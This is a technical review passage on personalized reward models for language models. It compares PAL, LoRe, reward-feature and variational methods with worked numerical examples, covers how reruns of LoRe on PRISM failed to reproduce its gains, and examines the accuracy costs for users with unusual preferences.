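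The Persona experiment simulated both the people and their disagreements. Each simulated person had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed only with statements that expressed it. There were two to six interests, with 10,000 simulated people for each. Given enough answers, accuracy approached 100 percent once the model had as many prototypes as there were interests. With more prototypes, though, new users had to give more answers. In a separate simulation reported in the preprint, adding prototypes reduced accuracy when each user had given too few answers.

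### Experiments with people's own choices

Adding prototypes made almost no difference to accuracy when the data were the Reddit workers' own choices. The preprint, which mentions no relabeling by length, reports 59.3 percent accuracy with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. On a larger version of the data, accuracy for existing users stayed between 60.7 and 61.0 percent as the number of prototypes went from one to ten.

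On Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of users' choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues used only one prototype. This gives every user the same ideal point for a given prompt, so the results concern efficiency, not personalization. PAL-B, with about 6 million trained parameters, scored 71.1 percent, close to the 71.9 percent of PickScore, which has nearly a billion. On the 42 percent of pairs in a newer test set that did not overlap with earlier training data, PAL-B scored 70.5 percent and PickScore 68.0.

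Chen and colleagues argue that common preference datasets contain little disagreement because of how researchers collect them. Annotators often follow a rubric that specifies what to value, so their choices reflect the rubric more than their own tastes. For the Reddit dataset, researchers kept only workers who agreed with them often enough, and a few of those workers supplied most of the data. Agreement with the researchers was also a criterion for hiring annotators for ImageReward, another image dataset.

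In Pick-a-Pic's training data, more than one user judged each of 12,487 pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of them, or 5.6 percent. They disagreed on none of the 1,261 such pairs in the validation set or the 1,453 in the test set. At the training rate, those sets would have had about 71 and 82 disagreements, so chance cannot explain their absence. Somebody may have removed disputed pairs when assembling the two sets. Personalization gives a model no advantage on pairs where all users agree.

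However, rubrics may not fully explain the flat Reddit results. The model got about 40 percent of choices wrong, and some of those errors could reflect real differences that its small network could not detect in the text, or idiosyncratic preferences that no shared prototype would predict. Marble and Tyler found something similar in surveys, where extra dimensions did not help even though the public disagreed a great deal.

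*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results for PAL. It tested PAL on data from real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and of PRISM, an international dataset focused on values and controversial subjects. The test included only users with at least five comparisons, and only pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. PAL scored 57 to 61 percent on Chatbot Arena and 54 to 57 percent on PRISM, depending on the underlying language model. Ordinary reward models of the same sizes, with no personalization, scored 68 to 69 percent on Chatbot Arena and 62 to 64 percent on PRISM.

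Those models had trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, while the typical Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven comparisons. The result shows that a lot of data about people in general can improve accuracy more than a few answers from one person, but it does not show that personalization itself lowers accuracy.

Blair and colleagues provide better evidence for the ideal point part of PAL. They studied 1,462 participants in online deliberations about subjects such as abortion and Brexit. They computed each person's ideal point from something the person had written, rather than from prototypes. A linear map, learned from votes on the same topic, placed these texts and other people's statements in one space. Given two statements, participants rated the one nearer their ideal point higher 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the one more similar to their own text in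 the original embeddings.

Replacing the linear map with a neural network lowered accuracy to 73.5 percent. Scoring statements by a product of user and statement vectors, without the term that all users share, made no difference on these votes but lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 73.3 percent on artificial examples that set wording against opinion. Blair and colleagues suggest that the shared term may capture a statement's quality.

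### Users outside the prototypes' region

A user's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the user's ideal point must lie within the region that the prototypes span. Two prototypes span a line segment, and three span a triangle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new users who fall outside this region. Their simulations don't test this case, because every simulated user lies inside the region spanned by the true prototypes.

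Suppose the horizontal axis measures detail and the vertical axis warmth, and f leaves positions unchanged. The prototypes are at (0, 0), which is brief and neutral, (2, 0), which is detailed and neutral, and (0, 2), which is brief and warm. A new user wants answers that are both detailed and warm, at (2, 2). The closest point in the triangle is (1, 1), halfway along its slanting edge. Now offer this user output A at (2, 2), exactly what they want, and output B at (0.5, 0.5):

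| Position | Lead of A over B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype at (0, 0) | −7.5 | 0.0006 |
| Prototype at (2, 0) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Prototype at (0, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Closest allowed point, (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| User's true ideal point, (2, 2) | 4.5 | 0.99 |

The user almost always chooses A, but PAL predicts B, and no other weights would change that. The lead changes linearly with position, so a user's lead is the weighted average of the prototypes' leads. If B leads for every prototype, it also leads for every mix of them. Asking the user more questions only makes the model more certain that the user belongs at the edge. PAL may still predict other choices well. For example, between outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0), it correctly predicts the first, but with probability 0.88 when the true figure is above 0.99.

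This averaging rule holds for PAL-B and for PAL-A with a linear map. When PAL-A uses a neural network, it mixes the prototypes before applying the map, which can bend the triangle into a curved surface. An output may then score higher than its alternative under some mixes, even though it scores lower under every prototype. But the user's estimated point must still lie on that surface, which is learned from other people's choices. In practice, the estimate also never quite reaches the edge, because PAL computes weights with a function that never outputs exactly zero.

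If the user in the example had been in the training data, the prototypes could have moved outward to include them. In a plane, a larger triangle around the same users predicts their choices equally well, since their weights can adjust. A prototype therefore need not correspond to any real group of people. However, PAL-B's prototypes have a fixed length, so they cannot move outward indefinitely. A model may also have too few prototypes. When Chen and colleagues fitted two prototypes to simulated users who were mixtures of three, the model's prototypes matched two of the true ones and missed the third.

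Like the Bayesian prior in the voting model, the restriction keeps the estimate for a user from becoming extreme when the user has made only a few choices and they all point in one direction.

Allowing negative weights would remove the boundary. Weights of −1, 1 and 1 on the three prototypes sum to one and put the user at (2, 2). *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes experiments with a related model that mixes reward functions and lets some users put negative weight on dimensions that others value. A developer who allowed negative weights in PAL would need another way to keep early estimates from becoming too extreme.

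Chen and colleagues propose adding prototypes over time as new kinds of users arrive. If many people wanted detailed and warm answers, PAL could use their combined choices to place the new prototype. If only one person did, PAL would have to learn the prototype from that person's choices alone, and the prototype would not reduce the data needed from that person, as prototypes were meant to do.

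## Low-rank reward models and the new user with few answers

PAL and a family of simpler models both rely on new users resembling earlier ones closely enough for a few answers to place them. The simpler models give everybody the same small set of reward functions and let people differ only in how much weight each function gets. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that about four answers per person were enough to predict new users' choices as accurately as those of users in the training data. Later tests were less favorable, and simple arithmetic suggests that unusual users gain the least from a few answers.

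### Shared reward functions and personal weights

The rewards that users would give to outputs form a table with a row for each user and a column for each output. With 1,000 users and 10,000 outputs, the table has 10 million cells, and users' choices provide evidence about only a few of them. Bose and colleagues assume that the table has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. With five shared rows, 55,000 numbers describe the whole table, 50,000 for the shared rows and five weights for each of the 1,000 users.

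A language model can produce too many outputs to list in a table, so LoRe replaces each shared row with a function that computes a score from the text. In the experiments, an existing reward model turns each prompt and output into 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers. A user's weights on the functions cannot be negative and must sum to one, as in PAL.

Suppose output A leads output B by 2 on the first of three shared functions, −1 on the second and −3 on the third. For a user with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A's overall lead is 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 71 percent chance that the user chooses A. For a user with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the lead is −1.9 and the chance is 13 percent.

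Training adjusts the functions and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. LoRe averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so a person with 100 comparisons counts no more than a person with four. LoRe places a new user the way PAL does, by fitting only that person's weights.

### LoRe's results and two reruns

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with an unpersonalized Bradley-Terry model built on the same 4,096 numbers. "Seen" users supplied training data, while new users gave only the answers that placed them. All the accuracy figures are for pairs that the models had not seen:

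| Data | Answers per seen user | Answers per new user | Unpersonalized, seen / new | LoRe, seen / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 45 | 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 50 | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | about 4 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

Each simulated PersonalLLM user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's main assumption is true by design for these users. The 40 Reddit workers and 1,286 PRISM participants made their own choices, which makes the PRISM result the most striking of the four.

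The gain of 10 points for new PRISM users is also hard to explain. If all users had the same weights, LoRe would reduce to a single weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, the same form as the unpersonalized model. The gain must therefore come from the roughly four answers each new user gave, or from differences in how well the two models were trained.

Two other teams ran LoRe on PRISM and found no gain. One was Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The other was Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. The accuracy for new users was:

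| Test on PRISM | Unpersonalized model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 56.5% |

A version of LoRe that alternates between updating the functions and the weights reached 60.3 percent in the last test, still below the unpersonalized model.

Both reruns differed from the original experiment in using language models of about half a billion parameters, which may be worse at detecting the differences that users care about. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Lee and colleagues enlarged the language model behind their own method from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, its accuracy on PRISM rose by only 0.7 points. They also did not give LoRe less data, since their new users supplied about ten answers each. Rezk and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to released code that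 does not reproduce published results, missing unpersonalized baselines and inconsistent choices of data.

In a test on Reddit summaries with two opposed styles of preference, LoRe scored 82.6 percent, compared with 73.7 for the unpersonalized model and 87.0 for PAL. LoRe's clearest gains, like PAL's, come from data in which people differ along a few strong, shared dimensions.

### Reward features and positions with uncertainty

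*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses nearly the same formula without LoRe's restriction on the weights, so a user can put a negative weight on a feature that others like. Finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible users. They did not give the model these features, so it had to learn its own. With ten answers from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70 percent of their other choices. Adjusting only the last layer of an unpersonalized model to the same answers gave no improvement. A model trained without data on who made each choice apparently keeps too little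 information about how people differ.

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error in the population. The gap vanishes as the number of people in the training data grows, even if each person gives only one answer, but if the number of people is fixed, the gap may remain however many answers each gives. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when they come from as many different people as possible. That helps to represent more kinds of people, but one answer provides very little information about the person who gave it.

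Lee and colleagues address that problem by giving each user a distribution over positions instead of a single point. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve, whose mean is an estimate of the user's position and whose variance is the uncertainty of that estimate. The model combines the curves, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one curve has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, their weights are 1 and 0.25. The combined curve has a mean of (1 + 0.75)/1.25 = 1.4 and a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The user's weight on each shared function depends on how close this combined curve is to a curve learned for that function.

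The combined variance depends on the variance of each comparison, not on whether the comparisons agree. Two comparisons that suggest positions of −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1, combine into a position of 0 with a variance of 0.5, so the user is placed in the middle with more certainty than either comparison had alone. The network can offset this by assigning a high variance to each comparison from a user whose comparisons conflict. In one of the paper's case studies, a user whose ten comparisons reflected five styles got a wider distribution than a user whose ten mostly reflected two.

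The model's predictions also move closer to 50 percent when a user's shared functions disagree. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two functions, and A leads B by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73 percent chance of choosing A, but the disagreement lowers this to 65 percent. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for an unpersonalized model. On one version of the Reddit data, however, the gap was slightly larger than the unpersonalized model's.

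Accuracy improved less. On PRISM, the model correctly predicted 61.6 percent of new users' choices, compared with 60.2 percent without personalization. Its advantage over PAL, the best of the other methods in that comparison, was largest, at 1.9 points, for users with a single answer.

Each team chose the number of shared functions differently:

| Model | A user's weights | Number of shared functions |
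|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Not negative, sum to one | Cross-validation over values from 2 to 50 |
| Reward features | Any numbers | Set in advance, with 32 in most comparisons |
| Variational factorization | Not negative, sum to one | Best of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which was 8 or 12 |

These numbers don't measure how many kinds of preference exist. The variational model did best with eight functions on PersonalLLM users, who are mixes of ten reward models. The reward-feature model needed at least 32 learned features to perform well on users who differed in only 13. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each person in the training data, which is of little use for new users. The functions are also partly a matter of convention, because users' choices do not fully determine the axes of a value space.

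### Why shrinkage costs unusual users most

A few answers can easily suggest an extreme position by chance, so models need a way to keep the estimate moderate. LoRe's formula for placing new users has none beyond its limits on which weights are allowed. After a single answer, the best fit puts all the weight on the shared function that most favors the chosen output. The reward-feature model doesn't restrict its weights. With 32 weights and ten answers, some set of weights will usually reproduce all ten answers, and doubling those weights fits even better. Developers can keep the weights smaller by stopping the fitting early or penalizing large weights.

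The Bayesian voting model uses its prior for this purpose. The default prior in a common software package is a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 1, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). With this prior, a person's estimated position is roughly a weighted average of 0 and the estimate from their answers alone. The weight on 0 is 1, and the weight on the answers is their total information, a measure of how precisely they locate the person.

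If each answer provides 0.25 units of information, four answers provide 1. The average estimate for a user whose true position is 2.0 is then 2.0 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.0. After 16 answers, the total information is 4 and the average estimate is 2.0 × 4/(1 + 4) = 1.6.

| Answers | Total information | Average estimate, user at 0.5 | Average estimate, user at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
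| 64 | 16 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

The model shrinks both users' distance from the average by the same proportion, but the error is much larger for the user at 2.0. If the model places this user at 1.0 after four answers, it will predict the wrong side on every item whose cutpoint lies between 1.0 and 2.0. For the user at 0.5, it will do so only on items with cutpoints between 0.25 and 0.5.

Developers still have good reason to use shrinkage. Without the prior, the average squared error after four answers would be about 1 for every user. With it, the error for a user at position x is about 0.25 + x²/4, which is lower for anyone within 1.73 units of the average. If positions follow the prior, that includes about 92 percent of users, and the average error over the whole population falls to 0.5. However, the error for the user at 2.0 rises to 1.25, and a developer who looks only at the average may not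 notice that about one user in twelve is worse off.

This arithmetic describes the voting model. In a reward model with a penalty on large weights, the pull works similarly, but its strength depends on the penalty and on how the developer trains the model.

### Why common questions say little about the edge

Information of 0.25 is also the most that an answer can provide when the item has a discrimination of 1. In a logistic model, the information is

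b² × P × (1 − P),

where b is the discrimination and P is the probability of one of the two answers. At the cutpoint P is 0.5, so with b = 1 the information is 0.25. It falls to 0.105 for a user two units away and to 0.045 for a user three units away, who gives the expected answer 95 percent of the time. That user would have to answer five or six such questions to provide as much information as one answer from somebody at the cutpoint.

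The difference is greater for questions with higher discrimination. With a discrimination of 2, the information rises to 1 at the cutpoint but is only about 0.01 three units away.

Suppose a developer asks every new user four questions that split the population evenly, so that all the cutpoints are at 0. With the same prior and b = 1, the model places a user who gives the right-hand answer every time at 1.04. No set of answers can produce a higher estimate, so the model cannot distinguish a user at 2 from a user at 5. The user at 2 sometimes gives the left-hand answer, so their average estimate is only about 0.8.

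Developers are nonetheless likely to choose such questions, because they reveal the most about people near the middle, where there are more people. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users and removed every pair on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. This was sensible for studying disagreement, but pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way may be the only ones that separate an unusual user from a very unusual one. In Congress, the lopsided votes that NOMINATE drops helped the Bayesian model distinguish between members on the far left.

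No short, fixed list of questions suits every user. Asking everyone about extreme options would not solve this, because a question with its cutpoint at 3 reveals as little about the average user as one with its cutpoint at 0 reveals about a user at 3.

### Choosing questions and reporting uncertainty

An adaptive system chooses each question based on the previous answers. The simplest rule is to pick an item whose cutpoint is near the current estimate. If the user in the example again gives the right-hand answer four times, the cutpoints move from 0 to about 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and the final estimate is 1.30 instead of 1.04. The gain is modest at first because the prior still largely determines the estimate, but it matters more with further answers because the system can keep choosing cutpoints farther out until the user starts to answer both ways.

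With many dimensions, closeness to a single cutpoint is not enough to identify a good question. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) use Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, which scores a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the person. The best questions are those where different plausible positions lead to confident but different predictions. If two positions are equally plausible, and one gives answer A a probability of 0.02 while the other gives it 0.98, the person's answer will nearly settle which position is right. If both give A a probability of 0.5, the answer is just as hard to predict but doesn't help distinguish between them.

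Reward models suit this approach because they can compute the positions of outputs that no user has judged. But if none of the shared functions reflects a preference, better questions cannot reveal it.

A model can also be used to calculate the uncertainty in a user's estimated position. After four answers with information of 0.25 each, the variance of the estimate is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A user placed at 1.0 therefore has a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, which includes the true position of 2.0. An assistant that uses only the estimate will treat the user's tastes as mildly unusual, but one that also uses the interval could ask another question or offer two different answers while the interval is still wide. The interval is reliable only if the response function is right, and the narrow standard errors for Ocasio-Cortez had the same problem.

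Seo and colleagues calculate standard errors for legislators without a prior on the ideal points, so nothing pulls a member toward the center. This is reasonable with hundreds of votes per member. Without a prior, a user with four answers that all point the same way would again have no finite best position.

### Letting people say they are undecided

Most preference data come from forced choices. If a person finds two outputs equally good, or cannot decide between them, the system still records a preference. Flanigan and Si distinguish these two cases with a model in which one person has several weighted priorities. The model adds up the evidence for each output separately, instead of keeping only the difference between them.

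Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4. Output A is more accurate by 0.5, and output B is kinder by 0.7. The evidence is then 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. Both are substantial and nearly equal, so the user is in conflict. If the outputs differed by only a tenth as much, the evidence would be 0.030 and 0.028, and the user would be indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the evidence for A and for B, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, so it predicts nearly even odds in both.

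People forced to choose may pick at random, favor one side or use a single priority. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that such behavior caused large errors on some measures of learning and modest errors on others. Letting people report conflict, indifference or indecision made learning considerably faster. An undecided answer suggests that the person is near a cutpoint, which limits their position from both directions, whereas an ordinary choice shows only which side they are probably on.

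There is some evidence that people could use such an option. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or describing the choice as difficult, and eight did so in at least two of their three decisions. Choosing between two chatbot replies is usually much less serious, so people may feel conflicted less often and indifferent more often.

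For unusual users, "neither" could also mean that both outputs are far from what they want. A system that took every refusal to choose to mean the user was near the cutpoint would move these people toward the middle. Developers could avoid this by offering "both are bad" as a separate answer from "no preference" and "hard to decide".

Some preferences would remain hidden even with these options. Flanigan and Si describe a person who mainly wants two recipients to benefit equally over two cases, but also slightly favors one of them, a relative. The wish for equality can't settle either case alone, because the right choice depends on who benefits in the other. The person's answers therefore reveal only the slight preference for the relative, and a system trained on them would give the relative everything. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal how much weight a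 priority like this has. An AI user might similarly want an assistant to recommend sources from a range of political views over many conversations, and no choice between two replies would reveal that preference.

### Better predictions without better text

A developer who has located a user accurately in the value space still has to produce text that the user likes. Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models that predict choices more accurately also lead to better text. Training a separate language model for each user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, this method takes several candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), adds the personalized reward for each to the language model's own score, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

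They first checked whether this combined score ranked the user's preferred response above the rejected one. Methods with more accurate reward models did only slightly better. On the Reddit data, the rank correlation between the accuracy of the reward model and the accuracy of the combined score ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Leaving ties aside, the more accurate of two reward models also gave the more accurate combined score 54 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

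They then built a test, Pref-LaMP, in which the generated text could be compared with something the user had written. The users were researchers, the prompts were abstracts, and the preferred response was the title the researcher had actually chosen. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated title shares with the real one. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the results included:

| Method | Accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 |
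|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward | | 45.5 |
| Unpersonalized reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| User's past examples in the prompt | | 48.9 |

The unpersonalized model and LoRe produced equally good titles, although their accuracy differed by almost 20 points. The two versions of LoRe differed in accuracy by as much, and the more accurate one produced worse titles. Adding relevant examples of the user's past preferences to the prompt worked best with this language model and with one of 3 billion parameters. With the two smaller models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, LoRe and the unpersonalized reward model both did better than adding examples.

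Evaluating generated text with the same reward model that helped produce it can be badly misleading. Rezk and colleagues found that one method improved on plain text in 99.8 percent of cases by its own reward model's scores, although its titles shared slightly fewer words with the real titles than the plain ones did.

The test is limited because a paper's title depends more on the paper than on its author's taste, and a title can be good without sharing words with the original. Reward-guided decoding also needs scores for unfinished text, while most of these reward models learned from complete responses.

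Other ways of using the reward have produced better results. One is to generate several complete responses and use the reward model to pick the best. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) shows that with a perfect reward function, the expected quality of the chosen response grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 100 helps as much as going from one to 10. Actual reward models are far from perfect. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the best model tested stayed below 76 percent accuracy in every subject area.

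Imperfect models may still help. Barreto and colleagues collected 30 answers from each simulated user, then had their model choose among up to 40 responses. The more candidates there were, the more often its choices beat those of an unpersonalized model. Lee and colleagues also found gains when their model chose among eight responses. In *P-GenRM* (2026), 8-billion-parameter language models trained with a personalized reward model received higher ratings than 70-billion-parameter models. Seo (2026) reports in *P-Check* that both reward accuracy and personalized text improved. Better accuracy can therefore lead to better text, but developers have to check that it does.

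In most of these studies, the people whose tastes the models had learned never saw the new text. Barreto and colleagues used simulated users, while Lee and colleagues and *P-GenRM* used AI judges. Bose and colleagues explain that nobody can ask the participants in an old dataset what they think of newly written responses. They warn that AI judges tend to favor common preferences and undervalue minority ones. For a user with unusual tastes, the judge may then make the same mistake as the reward model, and the evaluation would count that mistake as a success.

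## Users whose preferences few others share

An unpersonalized reward model works fairly well for people who agree with the majority, so personalization matters most for those who don't. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts their preferences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and reported results for individual users as well as averages.

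### Eight methods compared

The simplest method trained one reward model on all users' choices, and another trained a separate model for each user. Most of the others used one model for all users but gave it information about the person choosing. This information could be an ID, a learned user vector, a hidden variable inferred from past comparisons, or some of those comparisons.

| Dataset | Users | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
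|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | Simulated personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 | Human workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | Existing reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one whose choices match the majority's less than half the time. The only clear case is User 8 in PersonalLLM, a reward model that stands in for a person. Its choices match the majority's on 33 percent of pairs.

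This definition covers users who oppose the majority in general, but it misses those who differ mainly on a narrow set of items. Suppose a user follows the rules of a minority religion, which matter on 20 percent of items. If this user always disagrees with the majority on those items and agrees on 90 percent of the rest, overall agreement is 72 percent, well above the threshold.

The shared model with a learned user vector had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets. Separate models came second, and pooling users' data improved on them by up to 6 percent. When users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by as much as 36 percent. On the Reddit data, where workers mostly agreed, nearly all the methods did about equally well.

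The unpersonalized model failed to capture the preferences of User 8, the one minority user. The shared model with a user vector captured them only partly, and the separate model preserved them, so the method with the best average was not the best for this user. A separate model has an advantage here because nobody else's choices affect it, but it needs a lot of data. PersonalLLM supplies about 40,000 choices per user, far more than any chatbot user would give.

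For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, the best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which learns from many users how to predict choices from a few examples. It was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on all the data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than not personalizing at all. This is not surprising, because with so few users to choose from, even the most similar one may be very different.

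Personalization also made a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that already judged both well and trained it further on one user's choices at a time, and its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent. The drop was substantial after training on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS but small after training on the Reddit data. The P-SOUPS personas differ only in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, so the loss there was probably a side effect of the extra training and isn't evidence that these users wanted unsafe answers.

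### Average accuracy, gaps and the worst-served users

Developers can judge a personalized model by its average accuracy, by the gap in accuracy between groups, or by its accuracy for the worst-served users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that these criteria can rank the same two models differently.

They simulated two populations. In the first, called DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles. Two of the styles together account for 85 percent of the users, and the minority are the remaining 15 percent, split evenly among the other three styles. The second population consists of 100 PersonalLLM users. Its minority are the 15 percent whose choices the other users would least often share.

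| Population and model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average | Gap | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP, penalty on unequal results | 79.0% | 69.1% | **77.5%** | 9.9 points | 69.1% |
| DSP, extra weight on minority data | 76.4% | 72.7% | 75.8% | **3.7 points** | **72.7%** |
| PersonalLLM, PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | **88.7%** | 16.1 points | **75.0%** |
| PersonalLLM, minority specialist | 74.5% | 86.7% | 76.3% | **12.2 points** | 74.5% |

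On DSP, a developer looking only at the average would choose the penalty, but extra weight on minority data is better by the other two criteria. On PersonalLLM, the best method by the gap is the specialist, a shared model that Zhao and colleagues trained further on minority data alone. But this training cut majority accuracy by almost 15 points, making the majority the worst-served group, so a small gap can come with a large loss for the majority. A high average can also be misleading, because serving a small minority well may barely change it, as with the axis that added only 0.16 points.

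PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' method, is designed to help the minority without harming the majority. It first trains a specialist model for each group. It then trains a single model to reproduce the difference in reward that the specialist for a user's group would give each pair of outputs. Once trained, the single model works without a label for the user's group. On PersonalLLM, its minority accuracy was 75.0 percent, up from 70.3 percent for the shared model it started from, and its majority accuracy was also higher.

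Personalization did not always help minorities. GPO, the best method for new users in the study by Dong and colleagues, predicted only 34.0 percent of the PersonalLLM minority's choices, while the unpersonalized model predicted 56.7 percent. GPO did slightly better than the unpersonalized model for the majority.

PAFO would be harder to apply to real people. Zhao and colleagues could identify the PersonalLLM minority because they knew how every simulated user would judge every other user's pairs. With real users, developers would have to estimate those judgments, perhaps with a model that already predicts unusual users badly.

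### Training on the hardest users

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid group labels by putting more emphasis in training on the users the model currently predicts worst. Like LoRe, their meta reward model represents each user's preferences as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. To find good starting weights, they adjust the weights to a small part of a user's data, test them on the rest, and change the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better.

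Each user's test loss L then receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−(L − t)/g)),

where t is a threshold and g sets how sharply the weight rises around it. With t = 0.7 and g = 0.5, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a weight of 0.73, and one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27. Hard-to-predict users therefore influence training more, but the others still count. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold so high that only the hardest tenth stood out, overall accuracy fell and the hardest users did not benefit.

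On PRISM, the model correctly predicted 64.9 percent of new users' choices overall, but only 37.9 percent for the tenth of users it predicted worst. The extra weighting made little difference, since the figures without it were 64.5 and 37.2 percent. Learning the starting weights helped more, adding about 1.8 points both overall and for the worst-predicted tenth.

Bad luck could explain much of the low 37.9 percent figure, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 65 percent for every user, and each user has ten test choices. By chance alone, the tenth of users with the lowest scores would average about 37 percent. PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, and Cai and colleagues kept half of them for testing. Developers could avoid this problem by using one set of choices to find the worst-served users and another to measure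 their accuracy.

The Reddit data are better for this purpose because each worker had well over a thousand test choices. The meta reward model again did better than the other methods for the worst-served workers, though the worst tenth of 40 workers is at most four people.

The same experiments add to the doubts about LoRe. With features from a reward model of 8 billion parameters, LoRe scored 63.0 percent on PRISM, while an unpersonalized model scored 64.4 percent. The earlier reruns that found no gain used much smaller language models, so model size is now a less likely explanation for their results.

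*P-GenRM* reports a more reassuring result for PRISM. It sorts users into groups with similar preferences, some large and some very small. Accuracy was 65.3 percent over all choices and 65.2 percent when each group counted equally, so small groups did no worse on the whole. But accuracy could still differ greatly between groups, because the two averages match whenever accuracy is unrelated to group size.

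*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains reward models to rank pairs of responses about equally accurately for every demographic group. This may not help people with rare preferences, since they may be spread across all of these groups. There seems to be no audit from 2026 that compares the accuracy of text reward models across demographic groups of real users.

### Person-fit checks

Psychologists have long looked for individuals whom a model describes badly. A person-fit check compares someone's answers with those the model predicts for a person at that position. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists reasons for a poor fit, including guessing, cheating and, in health surveys, severe problems in one area of life. The check shows that a pattern of answers is unlikely under the model, but not why it occurred.

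One of the most popular measures, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes, is

l_z = (l − E) / S.

Here l is the log-likelihood of the person's answers, E is its mean under the model, and S is its standard deviation. A strongly negative score means the answers fit the model badly.

Suppose a model has estimated a user's position and predicts 20 new choices, each with a probability of 0.8. About 16 of the predictions should be correct, and the log-likelihood l has an expected value E of about −10.0 and a standard deviation S of about 2.5. If only 12 are correct, l is −15.6 and the score is −2.2. Even if the model described every user perfectly, chance would produce a result at least this poor for about 3 percent of them, so the check would wrongly flag about 300 of 10,000 such users.

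The check is even weaker with four choices. If the model predicts two of the four correctly, the user scores −1.5, and 18 percent of users the model describes well would score that low or lower.

The check also misses some of the users it would be most useful to find. A choice that the model gives a probability of one half does not affect the score, because both answers are equally likely under the model. If a value space has no axis for what a user cares about, the model may give many of that user's choices a probability near one half. The user would then pass the check, although the model contains almost no information about their preferences.

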